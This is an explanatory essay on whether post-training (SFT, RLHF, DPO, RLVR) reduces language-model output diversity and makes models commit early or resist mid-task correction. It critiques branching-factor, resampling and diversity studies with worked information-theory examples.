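# Does post-training make language models commit early and resist correction partway through a task?

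## What early commitment means and how it differs from low variety

Developers train large language models in two phases. In the first, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. In the second, called post-training, developers turn that text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and solves problems. A well-documented side effect of post-training is that when the model is asked the same question many times, its answers are far more alike than they were before post-training.

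A loss of variety after post-training does not establish that a model commits early. Early commitment means that the model settles early on where an answer is going and keeps going there despite its own mistakes, a tool result that contradicts it or a user who interrupts. If post-trained models do this, it matters a good deal for long tasks, where a wrong turn at the third step can spoil the forty that follow.

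### How a model writes, and what post-training changes

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, called the prefix. A sampling procedure picks one token, which is added to the prefix, and the process repeats. The probability of a response y₁…yₙ to a prompt x is the product of P(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) over every position t.

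The model cannot delete a token in this process. It can only add more, such as a sentence that retracts an earlier one. A user's interruption or a search tool's output becomes part of the prefix, as the model's own words do, and can change the answer only by changing the probabilities of later tokens.

A base model is a model trained only to predict text. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, begins with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, gambling law, plant breeders' rights and finally the Gregorian calendar. The output resembles the web text the model learned to predict.

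Lambert divides post-training into three kinds of optimisation. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), whose most common form is instruction tuning, trains the model on example prompts and responses by raising the probability of each response token given the tokens before it. Those earlier tokens always come from the example, so the model gets no practice in continuing from its own mistakes unless the examples contain errors and repairs.

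Preference training uses judgements about which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a model that can follow requests, collect human preferences, and train a separate reward model to predict them. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

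The newest kind is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks the final answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code, and training raises the probability of trajectories that pass. A trajectory is everything the model produces for the task, including its reasoning, tool calls and answer. Since the reward depends on the end result, a trajectory that contains a mistake and corrects it can receive as much reward as one that was right throughout.

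SFT reproduces however much variety its examples contain. The other methods favour the better response, and in their standard form only the drift penalty encourages a different good response the next time, so a loss of variety is unsurprising. The effect on error recovery is much harder to predict from the training objectives, and RLVR could plausibly improve or worsen it.

### Four separate claims

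Discussions of "rigid" models run together four claims that need different evidence:

- **Low variety:** repeated samples from the same prompt resemble one another.
- **Early commitment:** within a single trajectory, the final answer settles well before the end.
- **Poor self-correction:** after the model has written an error, the later text builds on the error and does not repair it.
- **Unresponsiveness:** relevant information arrives from outside, and the answer does not change as it should.

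Early commitment and low variety can occur separately. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question with "Yes" half the time and "No" half the time, then spends the rest of each response defending whichever word came first. Its answers vary as much as possible across samples, yet it commits to each one at the first word. Another model might work through a long multiplication digit by digit and always reach the right product. That product is predictable from the start, but if an experimenter changes a carried digit halfway through, it may well come out different, because the later steps use the earlier ones.

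A model has always committed to an answer by the time it finishes writing, but the timing varies. A common way to measure the timing is forced answering, in which the experimenter cuts off the reasoning at a chosen point and makes the model answer immediately. Under this test, the commitment point is the point after which the forced answer no longer changes.

A model can also respond well to new information without being good at correcting itself. It might carry a sign error through two pages of algebra and fix it as soon as a user points to the line. But changing course is not always right, because users are sometimes wrong and tools sometimes return bad results. Responsiveness therefore has to mean how much, and how correctly, a model changes its behaviour when it receives new information.

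### Entropy and information

The usual measure of variety is entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is the sum of −p ln p over all outcomes, where p is the probability of each outcome, and its unit is the nat. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has about 0.056 nats, and a coin with two heads has zero. For a language model, the exponential of the average next-token entropy is the branching factor, the effective number of plausible continuations at each step.

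Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and there is a 50% chance that the user supplies a correction showing that B is right. Three imaginary models behave as follows.

| Model | Chance of B without the correction | Chance of B with it | Entropy within each situation (nats) | Information the answer carries about the correction (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp and responsive | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
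| Evenly split | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Sharp and stuck | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.056 | 0 |

The sharp and responsive model is almost perfectly predictable in either situation, yet the correction almost always changes its answer. The evenly split model varies as much as two answers allow, but the correction has no effect on it. The variety of a model's answers therefore doesn't show whether it will respond to correction.

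The last column is mutual information. Tse, Pham and colleagues (2017), in *Lecture 2*, of a Stanford course on information theory, define it as the entropy of one variable minus the entropy that remains once the other is known. With Y for the answer and C for the situation, their definition rearranges to

H(Y) = I(C;Y) + H(Y|C).

The total variety of answers across all situations equals the variety explained by the situation plus the randomness left within each situation. This gives 0.693 = 0.637 + 0.056 for the sharp and responsive model and 0.693 = 0 + 0.693 for the evenly split model.

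A typical diversity experiment samples many times from a fixed prompt, which measures only the leftover term. The responsive model and the stuck one both score 0.056 on that measure. An experimenter can tell them apart only by varying the information and checking whether the answer changes.

Mutual information doesn't measure whether the model moves to the correct answer, so a model that reliably moved from B to A when told that B was right would score just as well. It also depends on how often the correction appears. If the correction appeared once in a hundred cases, the responsive model's score would fall from 0.637 to about 0.041 nats with no change in its behaviour. For most purposes, the shift in probability from 0.01 to 0.99 is easier to interpret.

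Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, applied this measure to real models. They define a question's susceptibility as the mutual information between the answer and a piece of context placed before the question. It ranges from zero, when context has no influence, to H(Y), when context fully determines the answer. They built questions on 122 kinds of fact, with 100 real and invented entities for each, and preceded them with short statements, some consistent with the model's training and some not. In the one model they examined closely, familiar entities had lower susceptibility than unfamiliar ones. The models were Pythia base models, so some resistance to new information exists before any post-training. They used next-token probabilities as a stand-in for the whole answer, a real limitation for answers longer than a word or two.

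### Why there may be a link all the same

In most writing, a paragraph that starts by defending a claim keeps defending it. Training on such writing rewards a model for continuations that fit the preceding text, even when that text is wrong. This is a reason to expect base models to correct themselves poorly too. A study of only post-trained models cannot measure how much post-training added to this tendency.

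Small probabilities also compound over a long response. If a model has a 1% chance of turning back to check its work at the end of each sentence, and the chances are independent, it will do so at least once in about 26% of thirty-sentence responses. With a 0.1% chance, the figure is about 3%. So a model that gives an alternative almost no probability may rarely reach it without help. The argument is much weaker once somebody intervenes, because a message pointing out a sign error changes the prefix, and the chance of turning back may then be high even if it was very low a moment earlier.

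For outside information, the better argument concerns the strength of evidence. Someone who gives A a probability of 0.99 and updates by Bayes' rule needs evidence 9,801 times likelier under B than under A to become 0.99 confident in B, compared with 99 times likelier for someone who starts from an even split. If post-training raises a model's confidence without a matching gain in accuracy, and if the model weighs new text in roughly this way, it will revise its beliefs too little. Both conditions can be tested. The finding about familiar entities is consistent with the second, but it falls well short of showing that models update by Bayes' rule.

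The identity also implies that mutual information cannot exceed H(Y), so a model whose answers barely vary across *all* situations cannot be responsive. A model whose answers vary little within one situation can still be responsive.

### The mode-collapse dispute of 2022 and 2023

Much of the intuition that predictable models are also hard to redirect comes from an argument on internet forums. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, compared text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions, with davinci, an older OpenAI base model. Mode collapse is a large loss of variety, with most samples falling on one or a few typical outputs. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97, while davinci's probabilities were fairly even, with 42 slightly more likely. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002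 tended to reply that there was no one answer. Conjecture also tried raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities before sampling. The outputs changed little at 1.4 and became incoherent at 1.9.

One of Conjecture's tests bears directly on early commitment. Conjecture took a finished answer to the bugs question, changed some words in the middle, and had the model continue from there at temperature 0, where it always takes the most probable token. After one edit the model wrote nearly the same closing sentence, and after a more drastic edit it repeated the original word for word. One of the later edits produced a different ending. Conjecture called these recurring endings attractors and found none like them in the base model.

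This is suggestive, but it rests on a few edits made by hand, with no counts. A closing line that leaves the matter to each individual would also fit after almost any middle section, so its return does not show that the model ignored something that should have changed its answer. The same post also shows that text-davinci-002 can be sensitive to context. When the prompt imitated a Python interpreter, its random numbers were more evenly distributed than davinci's.

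The post's original title named RLHF as the cause, but *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reported that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. According to OpenAI documentation that a commenter cited there, OpenAI trained the model with supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers rated 7 out of 7, and used RLHF for its successor, text-davinci-003. RLHF may still have contributed indirectly, since the rated outputs came from a mix of earlier models whose training OpenAI did not specify.

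A follow-up from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested base, fine-tuned and RLHF models on random-number prompts. The RLHF model did not collapse onto 97, and the base model's entropy was not consistently higher across four prompts. A possible reason given in the post is RLHF's drift penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks. The post also acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, published after the experiments, showed lower entropy after RLHF.

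The follow-up measured the spread of the answer token but did not repeat the test with edited text, so it did not test the attractor observation. A commenter made the related objection that per-token entropy can stay high even when every continuation leads to the same outcome, as when a strong chess player has many good moves and wins with all of them. The commenter also cited a model, described by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose stories all ended in a wedding party.

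Attempts to blame a single post-training method for the loss of variety have not held up well. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced one base model through several post-training routes and found that the stage at which diversity collapses varies with the training data.

### What an ideal test needs

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared how well base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models respond to information in the prompt. In one set of tests, the models used examples to predict things they could not have known beforehand, such as a particular person's next survey answer. The instruction-tuned version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On general capability tests, where examples mainly bring out an ability the model already has,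 it was less accurate in 2 of 24 comparisons and more accurate in 8.

Accuracy is the more reliable measure here because it depends only on which answer the model ranks first. Sorensen and colleagues also report prediction loss, on which the tuned Gemma and Qwen models did worse in all 50 comparisons, but loss penalises overconfidence, so a model can score badly merely by putting most of its probability on a few answers. One explanation they suggest, but do not test, is that instruction tuning creates strong priors that examples cannot easily override. The models had all the information before they began answering, so these results do not show whether they resist correction partway through an answer.

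An ideal test of resistance to correction partway through a task would give the same model, before and after post-training, an identical prefix and the same new information at the same point. Each version would continue the text many times with the information and many times without it, and the experimenter would compare how much the information raised each version's rate of correct answers. If the rate rose from 20% to 50% for the base model and from 5% to 70% for the post-trained model, the post-trained model would be wrong more often without the information but more responsive to it. The test would also need some false corrections, to check whether a model simply accepts any correction, and prefixes written by both versions, because text written by one may be unusual for the other.

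## How many continuations stay open in base and aligned models

A correction halfway through an answer works by changing the probabilities of later tokens, so its effect may depend on how concentrated those probabilities already are. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this concentration in base models and their post-trained versions, which they call aligned models. They found a large difference and argued that post-trained models lock into their trajectories. The measurements hold up fairly well, but the experiment they used to argue for lock-in cannot support that conclusion.

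### From entropy to branching factor

Their measure is the branching factor introduced earlier, which they derive by treating a model's possible responses to a prompt as the leaves of a tree. If responses are N tokens long and have a total entropy of H, then exp(H) is the effective number of responses, meaning the number of equally likely responses that would be just as hard to predict. A tree that splits B ways at every step has B^N leaves after N steps. Setting B^N equal to exp(H) gives

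B = exp(H / N).

A stretch of ten tokens has about 6 effective continuations (1.2¹⁰) when B = 1.2 and about 62 billion (12¹⁰) when B = 12.

Even a branching factor of 1.2 allows about 83 million different responses over a hundred tokens. A model would average 1.2 if it chose between two equally likely words about once every four tokens and had no choice in between. Many of these responses would mean the same thing, since the measure counts "Sure" and "Certainly" as separate branches even when the text after them is identical.

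A single average also doesn't show where in a response the choices occur. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two-token responses. One model chooses between two tokens at each step, while another chooses among four tokens at the first step and then has only one way to continue. Both have four equally likely responses and a branching factor of 2, but the second model has committed after one token. The results by position, which Yang and colleagues calculated for every five tokens, are therefore more useful here than the overall averages.

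A model can write too many different responses to list, so the paper estimates the branching factor from 50 sampled responses. For short responses, it computes the full entropy at each position and averages the results. For longer ones, it uses −(1/n) ln P(y | x), the average surprise per token of a response y to a prompt x, which requires only the probabilities of the n tokens the model chose. The expected surprise at each step equals the entropy, so the gap between the actual surprise and the entropy has a mean of zero, whatever text came before. The gaps at different steps are therefore uncorrelated. If each gap has a variance of at most C, their average over n tokens has a variance of at most C/n, which shrinks towards zero as the response gets longer.

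The estimates are better for comparing two versions of a model than as absolute numbers. Small samples miss rare stretches of high-entropy text, and the estimate for one Llama 3 model kept rising as the sample grew from 4 to 64 responses. Values from different model families are not comparable because each family splits text into tokens differently.

Another limitation matters more for early commitment. Yang and colleagues sampled with a top-p of 0.9, which keeps the most probable tokens until they add up to 90% and discards the rest, and they computed entropy only over the tokens that remained. If a model has a 92% chance of continuing its argument and an 8% chance of writing "Wait", then "Wait" is discarded and the branching factor at that point is exactly 1. If the chances are 88% and 12%, both options remain and the branching factor is 1.44. A slight sharpening of the distribution can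 therefore look like the complete loss of an alternative, and the measure cannot detect the rare changes of mind that self-correction may depend on.

### The size of the gap

The main experiments used Llama 2 and Llama 3 models from Meta, in sizes from 8 to 70 billion parameters, each in a base and a post-trained version. The tasks were:

- multiple-choice exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU
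- writing on a topic while avoiding banned words
- continuing BBC news articles published after the models' training data ended
- writing stories from human-written plots
- continuing strings of random tokens.

Over whole responses, the base models' branching factor was usually two to five times that of the post-trained models. At the first few positions the gap could reach tenfold, with a branching factor of about 12 for a base model and 1.2 for its post-trained version. Yang and colleagues also varied model size, model generation and the amount of information in the prompt, but post-training had by far the largest effect. They found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and the Allen Institute for AI's open model OLMo-2, though the gap was smallest in OLMo-2.

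In most cases the branching factor also fell as the response went on. More information in the prompt mainly changed where it started and how fast it fell, and it ended at roughly the same level. In the banned-words task, a longer list of banned words could raise the branching factor, contrary to the expectation that more information narrows the options.

The post-trained models received each prompt inside their official chat template, the fixed markup that marks whose turn it is, and the base models did not. A base model given only a story plot has to infer what kind of document it is continuing, which may account for some of the tenfold gap at the start. Figures on the project page, *Investigating LLM Probability Concentration via Branching Factor (BF)*, fit this explanation. They come from 200 science and mathematics questions from MMLU, and the accuracy tests included five worked examples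 in the prompt, which show even a base model what format to use.

| Model | Branching factor at the first token | Branching factor over the whole response | Accuracy, cautious sampling (%) | Accuracy, loose sampling (%) | Spread of single-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 2.41 | 1.31 | 78.0 | 63.5 | 27.78 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 2.44 | 1.28 | 78.5 | 75.9 | 16.37 |
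| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 2.53 | 1.35 | 54.0 | 37.0 | 36.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.73 | 1.31 | 63.0 | 50.5 | 31.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1.77 | 1.23 | 66.3 | 59.7 | 27.10 |

Cautious sampling uses a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9. Loose sampling uses a temperature of 1 and discards no tokens. The branching factors and spreads come from cautious sampling. The spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across 100 resamplings of the data, with one answer per question.

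Here the gap between base and Instruct models nearly disappears, and the Instruct models keep slightly more continuations open at the first token. Yang and colleagues warn that a low temperature compresses all the values and makes comparison harder, which is surely part of the reason. Still, "12 against 1.2" describes only the opening of a response under one set of conditions, not the general effect of post-training.

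The two 70B models have almost the same accuracy under cautious sampling and almost the same branching factor, but the Instruct model's spread is much smaller. Its final answers are evidently more consistent, even though its wording is about as varied as the base model's. Yang and colleagues treat the branching factor as a good predictor of consistency, and within each model size the ranking is as they expect. But the prediction is loose, since a difference of 0.03 in the branching factor goes with a large difference in spread at 70B, while a difference of 0.04 goes with a small one at 8B.

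Loose sampling also reduced accuracy less in the post-trained models. The 70B base model lost 14.5 points and its Instruct version lost 2.6. The simpler explanation, given by Yang and colleagues, is that a model with few plausible alternatives seldom picks a bad token, even at a high temperature. Post-trained models might instead recover better from bad tokens, which would count against the idea that they cannot change course. The accuracy figures cannot separate the two explanations, because they don't show how often each model went wrong and then recovered.

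The last model in the table belongs to a group that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made by SFT on long reasoning written by its larger R1 model. These reasoning-distilled models had the lowest branching factor at both sizes. Length doesn't explain the difference, even though they write much longer responses and the branching factor falls as a response goes on. When Yang and colleagues cut the MMLU responses of the distilled and Instruct models to the same lengths, the distilled models were lower at every length, including the shortest. Both groups have had post-training, so the comparison shows only that one kind lowers the branching factor more than another.

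### Training stages and a few borrowed words

Yang and colleagues also measured the branching factor at checkpoints saved between training stages, using the story-writing task. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, SFT cut it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO cut it more than SFT did, by 25.6% compared with 14.9%.

They then measured a public set of checkpoints that start from one SFT model and continue training with different methods. SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. DPO and PPO (proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used for RLHF) each lowered it further to 2.17. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a dissertation that includes the same study, gives 2.19 for PPO. On a log scale, SFT accounts for about 87% of the total fall to 2.17. Iterative DPO, which repeats DPO on fresh pairs of the model's own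 responses, kept some of the variety that standard DPO and PPO lost.

Yang and colleagues explain that last result by saying that iterative DPO keeps training on up-to-date responses, whereas DPO and PPO are tied to fixed data. Ordinary DPO does use fixed data, but PPO generates new responses throughout training. If fresh responses preserved variety, PPO should have preserved it too. All these stage results rest on eleven story plots, which are too few to rank training methods. They do agree with Karouzos and colleagues' finding that no single stage is always responsible for the loss of variety.

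Another experiment tested how much text it takes to narrow a base model's range of continuations. The base version of Llama-3-70B wrote most of each response, but whenever its most probable next token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word. The branching factor dropped, though more slowly on MMLU than on a set of general instructions, and most of the borrowed words came near the start of the response. Yang and colleagues take this as support for the hypothesis that post-training mostly steers a model towards low-entropy text it could already produce, through stylistic openings such as "Sure".

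The hypothesis is plausible, but the experiment could test it more cleanly. The smaller model supplied text exactly where the base model was least certain, so part of the drop may come from removing the base model's most open choices. Supplying one short opening and letting the base model write the rest would be a more convincing test. If the hypothesis is right, it matters for correction, because a model whose range of continuations narrows because of the text before it may regain a wider range when that text changes.

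### Random text in place of the model's own words

Yang and colleagues tested something close to this in three pairs of base and post-trained models. They let each model generate normally and recorded its branching factor at each position. Then they replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of the response with the same number of random tokens and let the model continue from there.

In every pair, the branching factor jumped where the random text ended, then generally fell as the model kept writing. The post-trained models followed the same pattern, but their branching factors were lower and fell faster. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's branching factor was only about 1.1 to 1.4 throughout. Sampling noise could distort a curve that low, so Yang and colleagues treat its result with caution.

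A base model also becomes more predictable as it conditions on more of its own text, even when it starts from meaningless random text, so post-training does not cause the fall in branching factor during a response. Post-training does determine how low the branching factor starts and how steeply it falls.

This narrowing does not have to happen at every step. A model that always opens with "Sure" and then chooses between two equally likely words has zero entropy at the first token and 0.693 nats at the second. *Let it Calm* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on sampling during reinforcement learning, claims that the expected entropy at each step is at least as high as at the next. It presents this as a consequence of the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing can lose information but never add it. The claim holds for processes whose statistics stay the same over time,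 but not for language models in general. *LLM Probability Concentration* more carefully describes the decline as a strong tendency with local exceptions.

The jump after random text also shows that a low branching factor is not permanent, even in a post-trained model. This is some evidence against the strongest version of the rigidity claim, but it is weak evidence about correction. The random tokens replaced what the model had written, so there was no earlier reasoning left for the new text to overcome. A model that has just read gibberish may also be unsure what kind of text comes next without reconsidering any answer.

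### Feedback that invalidates a plan

Yang and colleagues wrote four scenarios for a further experiment, which used meaningful information. In each prompt, they told the model that it was an agent in an environment and should keep a multi-step plan, update it after each message, and choose the next action. They then gave it a task, the current state, a partial plan and one message of feedback from the environment, and asked for a revised plan if needed, the next reasoning step and an action.

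| Scenario and plan | Feedback in the control condition | Feedback in the adversarial condition |
|---|---|---|
| Chess endgame with a white king and queen against a black king. Restrict the black king, then bring the white king closer. | The queen now has better control of the seventh rank. | The black king has an escape square, and direct checks risk stalemate or repetition. |
| Warehouse robot with a fragile package. Go through corridor B and put the package on a padded tray at the packing station. | The robot is in corridor B and the package is stable. | A cart is blocking corridor B and the grip sensor shows instability. |
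| Debugging a program that processes CSV files. Reproduce the failing row, verify the schema checks, then patch the smallest faulty part. | The program correctly rejects the malformed timestamp. | The schema check passes, but the file can be empty, and the parser then returns nothing without an error. |
| Rescue drone looking for a missing person. Enter room R3, scan it, and go back through the hallway if the beacon weakens. | The drone is in R3 and the way back is clear. | Smoke fills R3, the beacon signal bounced off a metal door, and battery use is up. |

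In a third condition, the feedback was a string of random characters. Within each scenario, the task, state and plan were the same in every condition, so any difference in the model's next continuation came from the feedback.

Both the adversarial feedback and the random characters raised the branching factor above the control level. The rise was largest in the less heavily post-trained models and sometimes close to zero in the most heavily post-trained ones. This is the closest the study comes to testing responsiveness, but it may not show that post-trained models respond less to bad news.

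Suppose the robot can only continue down corridor B or take a detour. After the control feedback, a model has a 97% chance of continuing, so the branching factor for this choice is 1.14. When the cart appears, the branching factor stays at 1.14 whether the model keeps its 97% chance of continuing or switches to a 97% chance of taking the detour. Zero rise in the branching factor therefore fits both the stuck model and the responsive one from the earlier table.

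The random characters also raised the branching factor, even though they contain nothing to respond to and the sensible reaction is to carry on with the plan or ask for the message again. The branching factor therefore measures something closer to surprise than to the correct use of information.

The size of the rise may also depend on whether it is measured as an absolute change or a percentage. If feedback raised the branching factor by 20% in two models, a base model that started at 5 would go up by 1, while a post-trained model that started at 1.2 would go up by 0.24. If Yang and colleagues measured the absolute change, the lower starting point of post-trained models would account for part of their smaller rise.

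The design further limits the evidence. The experimenters wrote the plan, and the feedback was already in the prompt when the model began to write, so the model had not committed to anything itself. They also generated all the prompts from only four scenarios. The next step would be to read the outputs and count how often each model abandoned the blocked corridor. With the same prompts and the matched control, that would measure responsiveness directly and show whether the small rise in post-trained models comes from ignoring the cart or from promptly going around it.

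### Starting again from the middle of a response

The claim that post-trained models lock into trajectories rests mainly on a resampling experiment. Yang and colleagues took MMLU responses from the reasoning-distilled Llama 8B model, kept the text up to the 25th or 200th token, and had the model write a new continuation from there. They report that performance dropped substantially at both positions, and sharply at the later one. They infer that the model is "actively locking into trajectories", so leaving the original path late tends to hurt performance. They recommend branching early when sampling several attempts at a question.

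The reported drop is puzzling, because under the procedure as described there should be no drop in accuracy at all. Yang sets the procedure out step by step in the dissertation. Take the prefix y₍<t₎ that the model generated, sample a new continuation y′₍≥t₎ from the model's own distribution given that prefix, and evaluate the combined response. Let c be 1 if a response is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The expected accuracy of the resampled responses is

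Σ P(y₍<t₎ | x) · P(y′₍≥t₎ | x, y₍<t₎) · c(y₍<t₎, y′₍≥t₎),

where the sum runs over all prefixes and continuations. By the product rule for a model's probabilities, the first two factors multiply to the probability of the whole response given the prompt. The sum is therefore the expected accuracy of an ordinary response. The original continuation was itself one random draw from the same distribution, and nothing makes a new draw worse than the old one.

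Suppose that on some question half of all prefixes are good, with a 90% chance of leading to the right answer, and half are poor, with a 30% chance. Ordinary responses are then right 60% of the time. Keeping each prefix and resampling the rest also gives 60% on average, because the good prefixes still succeed 90% of the time and the poor ones 30%. The two averages are equal whether the prefix ends at token 25, token 200 or anywhere else. They are also equal for every model, however rigid or flexible, so accuracy in this experiment cannot show whether a model commits early.

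Something other than the stated procedure must have produced the drop, apart from chance variation. There are several candidates.

If the experimenters resampled only from correct responses, accuracy would start at 100% and could only fall. In the example, three quarters of the correct responses have good prefixes, so resampling from the correct responses gives 75% accuracy. But this selection makes early resampling look worse than late resampling, because a late prefix from a correct response usually already contains most of the solution, so it doesn't fit a sharper drop at token 200.

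Only responses of at least 200 tokens can be resampled at token 200. If harder questions tend to get longer responses, and the experimenters dropped the shorter ones, accuracy at that position would be lower whatever the model did.

The equality would not hold if the new continuation were sampled differently, whether at a higher temperature, with a tighter length limit or under a rule against repeating the original token. Such a rule would do the most harm where the model is most certain, because it would exclude the only token that makes sense. The stated procedure includes no such rule and no change to the decoding settings, although an earlier version of the paper describes the procedure as forcing the model onto a different path and refers to "forcing unlikely continuations", which would fit such a rule.

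The most likely explanation is that the score comes from a majority vote, where several continuations are sampled and the most common answer is taken, as Yang and colleagues did in their tests of consistency. *Let it Calm*, which shares an author with the original study, repeated the resampling experiment on the same kind of distilled model and reports its score as Maj@k, the accuracy of a majority vote among k samples. It found that early branching gave better results than late branching.

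Majority voting helps because independent samples make different mistakes, but continuations of the same prefix tend to share its mistakes. In the example, fifteen fresh responses, each with a 60% chance of being right, produce a correct majority about 79% of the time. Fifteen continuations of a single prefix produce a correct majority almost always if the prefix is good, but only 5% of the time if it is poor, for an average of about 52%. The majority is right less often even though the average continuation is still right 60% of the time.

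If majority voting explains the result, branching early is sound advice for anyone who plans to take a vote. The result is also some evidence about commitment, though not the kind Yang and colleagues describe. When late branching scores worse, later prefixes probably do more to determine the answer. But this must happen eventually in any model, since a prefix that already includes the answer determines it completely. The experiment tested one post-trained model and no base model, so it cannot show that post-training makes this happen earlier. It also introduced no new information, so it cannot show whether a user or a tool could have changed the outcome.

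A better measure of commitment would use the same samples to compare how often two continuations of the same prefix agree with how often two separate responses agree. In the example, two continuations of a shared prefix are both right or both wrong 70% of the time, compared with 52% for two separate responses. The point where agreement rises most steeply as the prefix gets longer shows where the answer settles. Running the test on a base model and its post-trained version would show whether post-training moves that point.

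## Which training stage narrows the outputs

In the OLMo-2 results, SFT removed more variety than DPO from the smaller model and less from the larger one. Karouzos and colleagues studied the question more thoroughly with Olmo 3, a later generation of those models whose training data and checkpoints from every stage have been published by the Allen Institute for AI. They found that which stage narrows the outputs depends on the training data, though their evidence is mainly one comparison. A version trained with SFT on text from only two other models lost most of its variety during that stage, while a version with broader SFT data lost much of its variety later, during DPO.

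### Three routes from one base model

The study covers 13 models with 7 billion parameters each. One is the base model, and the other twelve descend from it in three lineages:

- **Think** models write out their reasoning before answering. Their SFT data are about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two "teacher" models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and RLVR follow.
- **Instruct** models answer directly. They start from the Think model as it stood after SFT and go through a second round of SFT, on about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. DPO and RLVR follow here too.
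- **RL-Zero** models skip SFT and DPO. Each of the six went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or general tasks.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, most of which had 500 prompts. The tasks include summaries, programming, stories and contested moral questions. They deleted the Think models' reasoning before measuring anything, so every figure describes only the final answers.

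Their main measure, SBERT diversity, uses a separate model that turns each answer into a vector, with similar meanings giving vectors that point in similar directions. For K answers with vectors e₁…e_K, the score is

D = 1 − average of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs.

A score of 0 means that all the answers have practically the same meaning. The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers, here between 1 and 16. EAD counts distinct word sequences and corrects for length. NLI diversity uses a classifier to detect whether one answer implies or contradicts another. The score exceeds 1 when contradictions outweigh implications.

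How much post-training appears to narrow a model's outputs depends heavily on the measure of diversity. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) found that SFT and reward-based training affect token-level variety and whole-output variety differently. In Olmo 3, the final Think model's stories use a wider range of phrases than the base model's (EAD rises from 0.23 to 0.80) but are much more alike in meaning (SBERT diversity falls from 0.54 to 0.20). On PRISM, a set of questions about contested values, the Think model lost 78% of its SBERT diversity, yet its answers still contradicted one another on balance, with an NLI score of 1.04. Two answers can share a subject and a tone while taking opposite sides, so low SBERT diversity does not prove that a model always reaches the same conclusion.

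### What each stage removed

The table gives the average change in SBERT diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

The −38 for Instruct combines the effects of two rounds of SFT. The first, shared with Think, cut diversity to 38% of the base level, and the second raised it to 62%, with increases on 13 of the 15 tasks. On the three mathematics tasks, diversity also rose among correct answers alone, so the model was not just making more varied mistakes. SFT can therefore increase diversity as well as reduce it, which is the study's best evidence that the training data matter.

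Some of the restored variety was not worth having. After the first round of SFT, a judge model preferred the Think model's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles to the reference summaries 97% of the time. That rate fell to 20% after the second round of SFT, then rose to 95% after DPO, which also cut the SBERT score from 0.223 to 0.075. Part of the variety that the table shows being lost during DPO probably came from bad summaries.

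RL-Zero's 93% is also weak evidence of how much variety reinforcement learning would remove if it changed a model as much as SFT did, because RL-Zero training hardly improved the models on many tasks. They got between 50% and 61% of grade-school mathematics problems right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

Karouzos and colleagues also checked how much of the narrowing came from eliminating errors, by comparing diversity among all answers with diversity among correct ones. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the loss of diversity remained among correct answers. The figure was 57–64% in mathematics, 38% on one programming test and under 10% on another. The last figure is uncertain because the base model solved only 1.6% of those problems on its first attempt, which left few correct programs to compare.

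Low variety makes repeated sampling less useful. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and a Think model with its reasoning switched off were both right about 49% of the time, but a majority vote over 16 answers added 15 points for the RL-Zero model and 7 for the Think model. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, voting lowered every model's score, including the base model's, so post-training can't be the only reason a model's most common answer is wrong.

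### Switching off the written reasoning

Think models write out their reasoning and Instruct models do not, so Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the reasoning itself narrows the answers. They started the Think models' responses with an empty reasoning block, which made the models answer at once. They report that this did not restore variety in any task.

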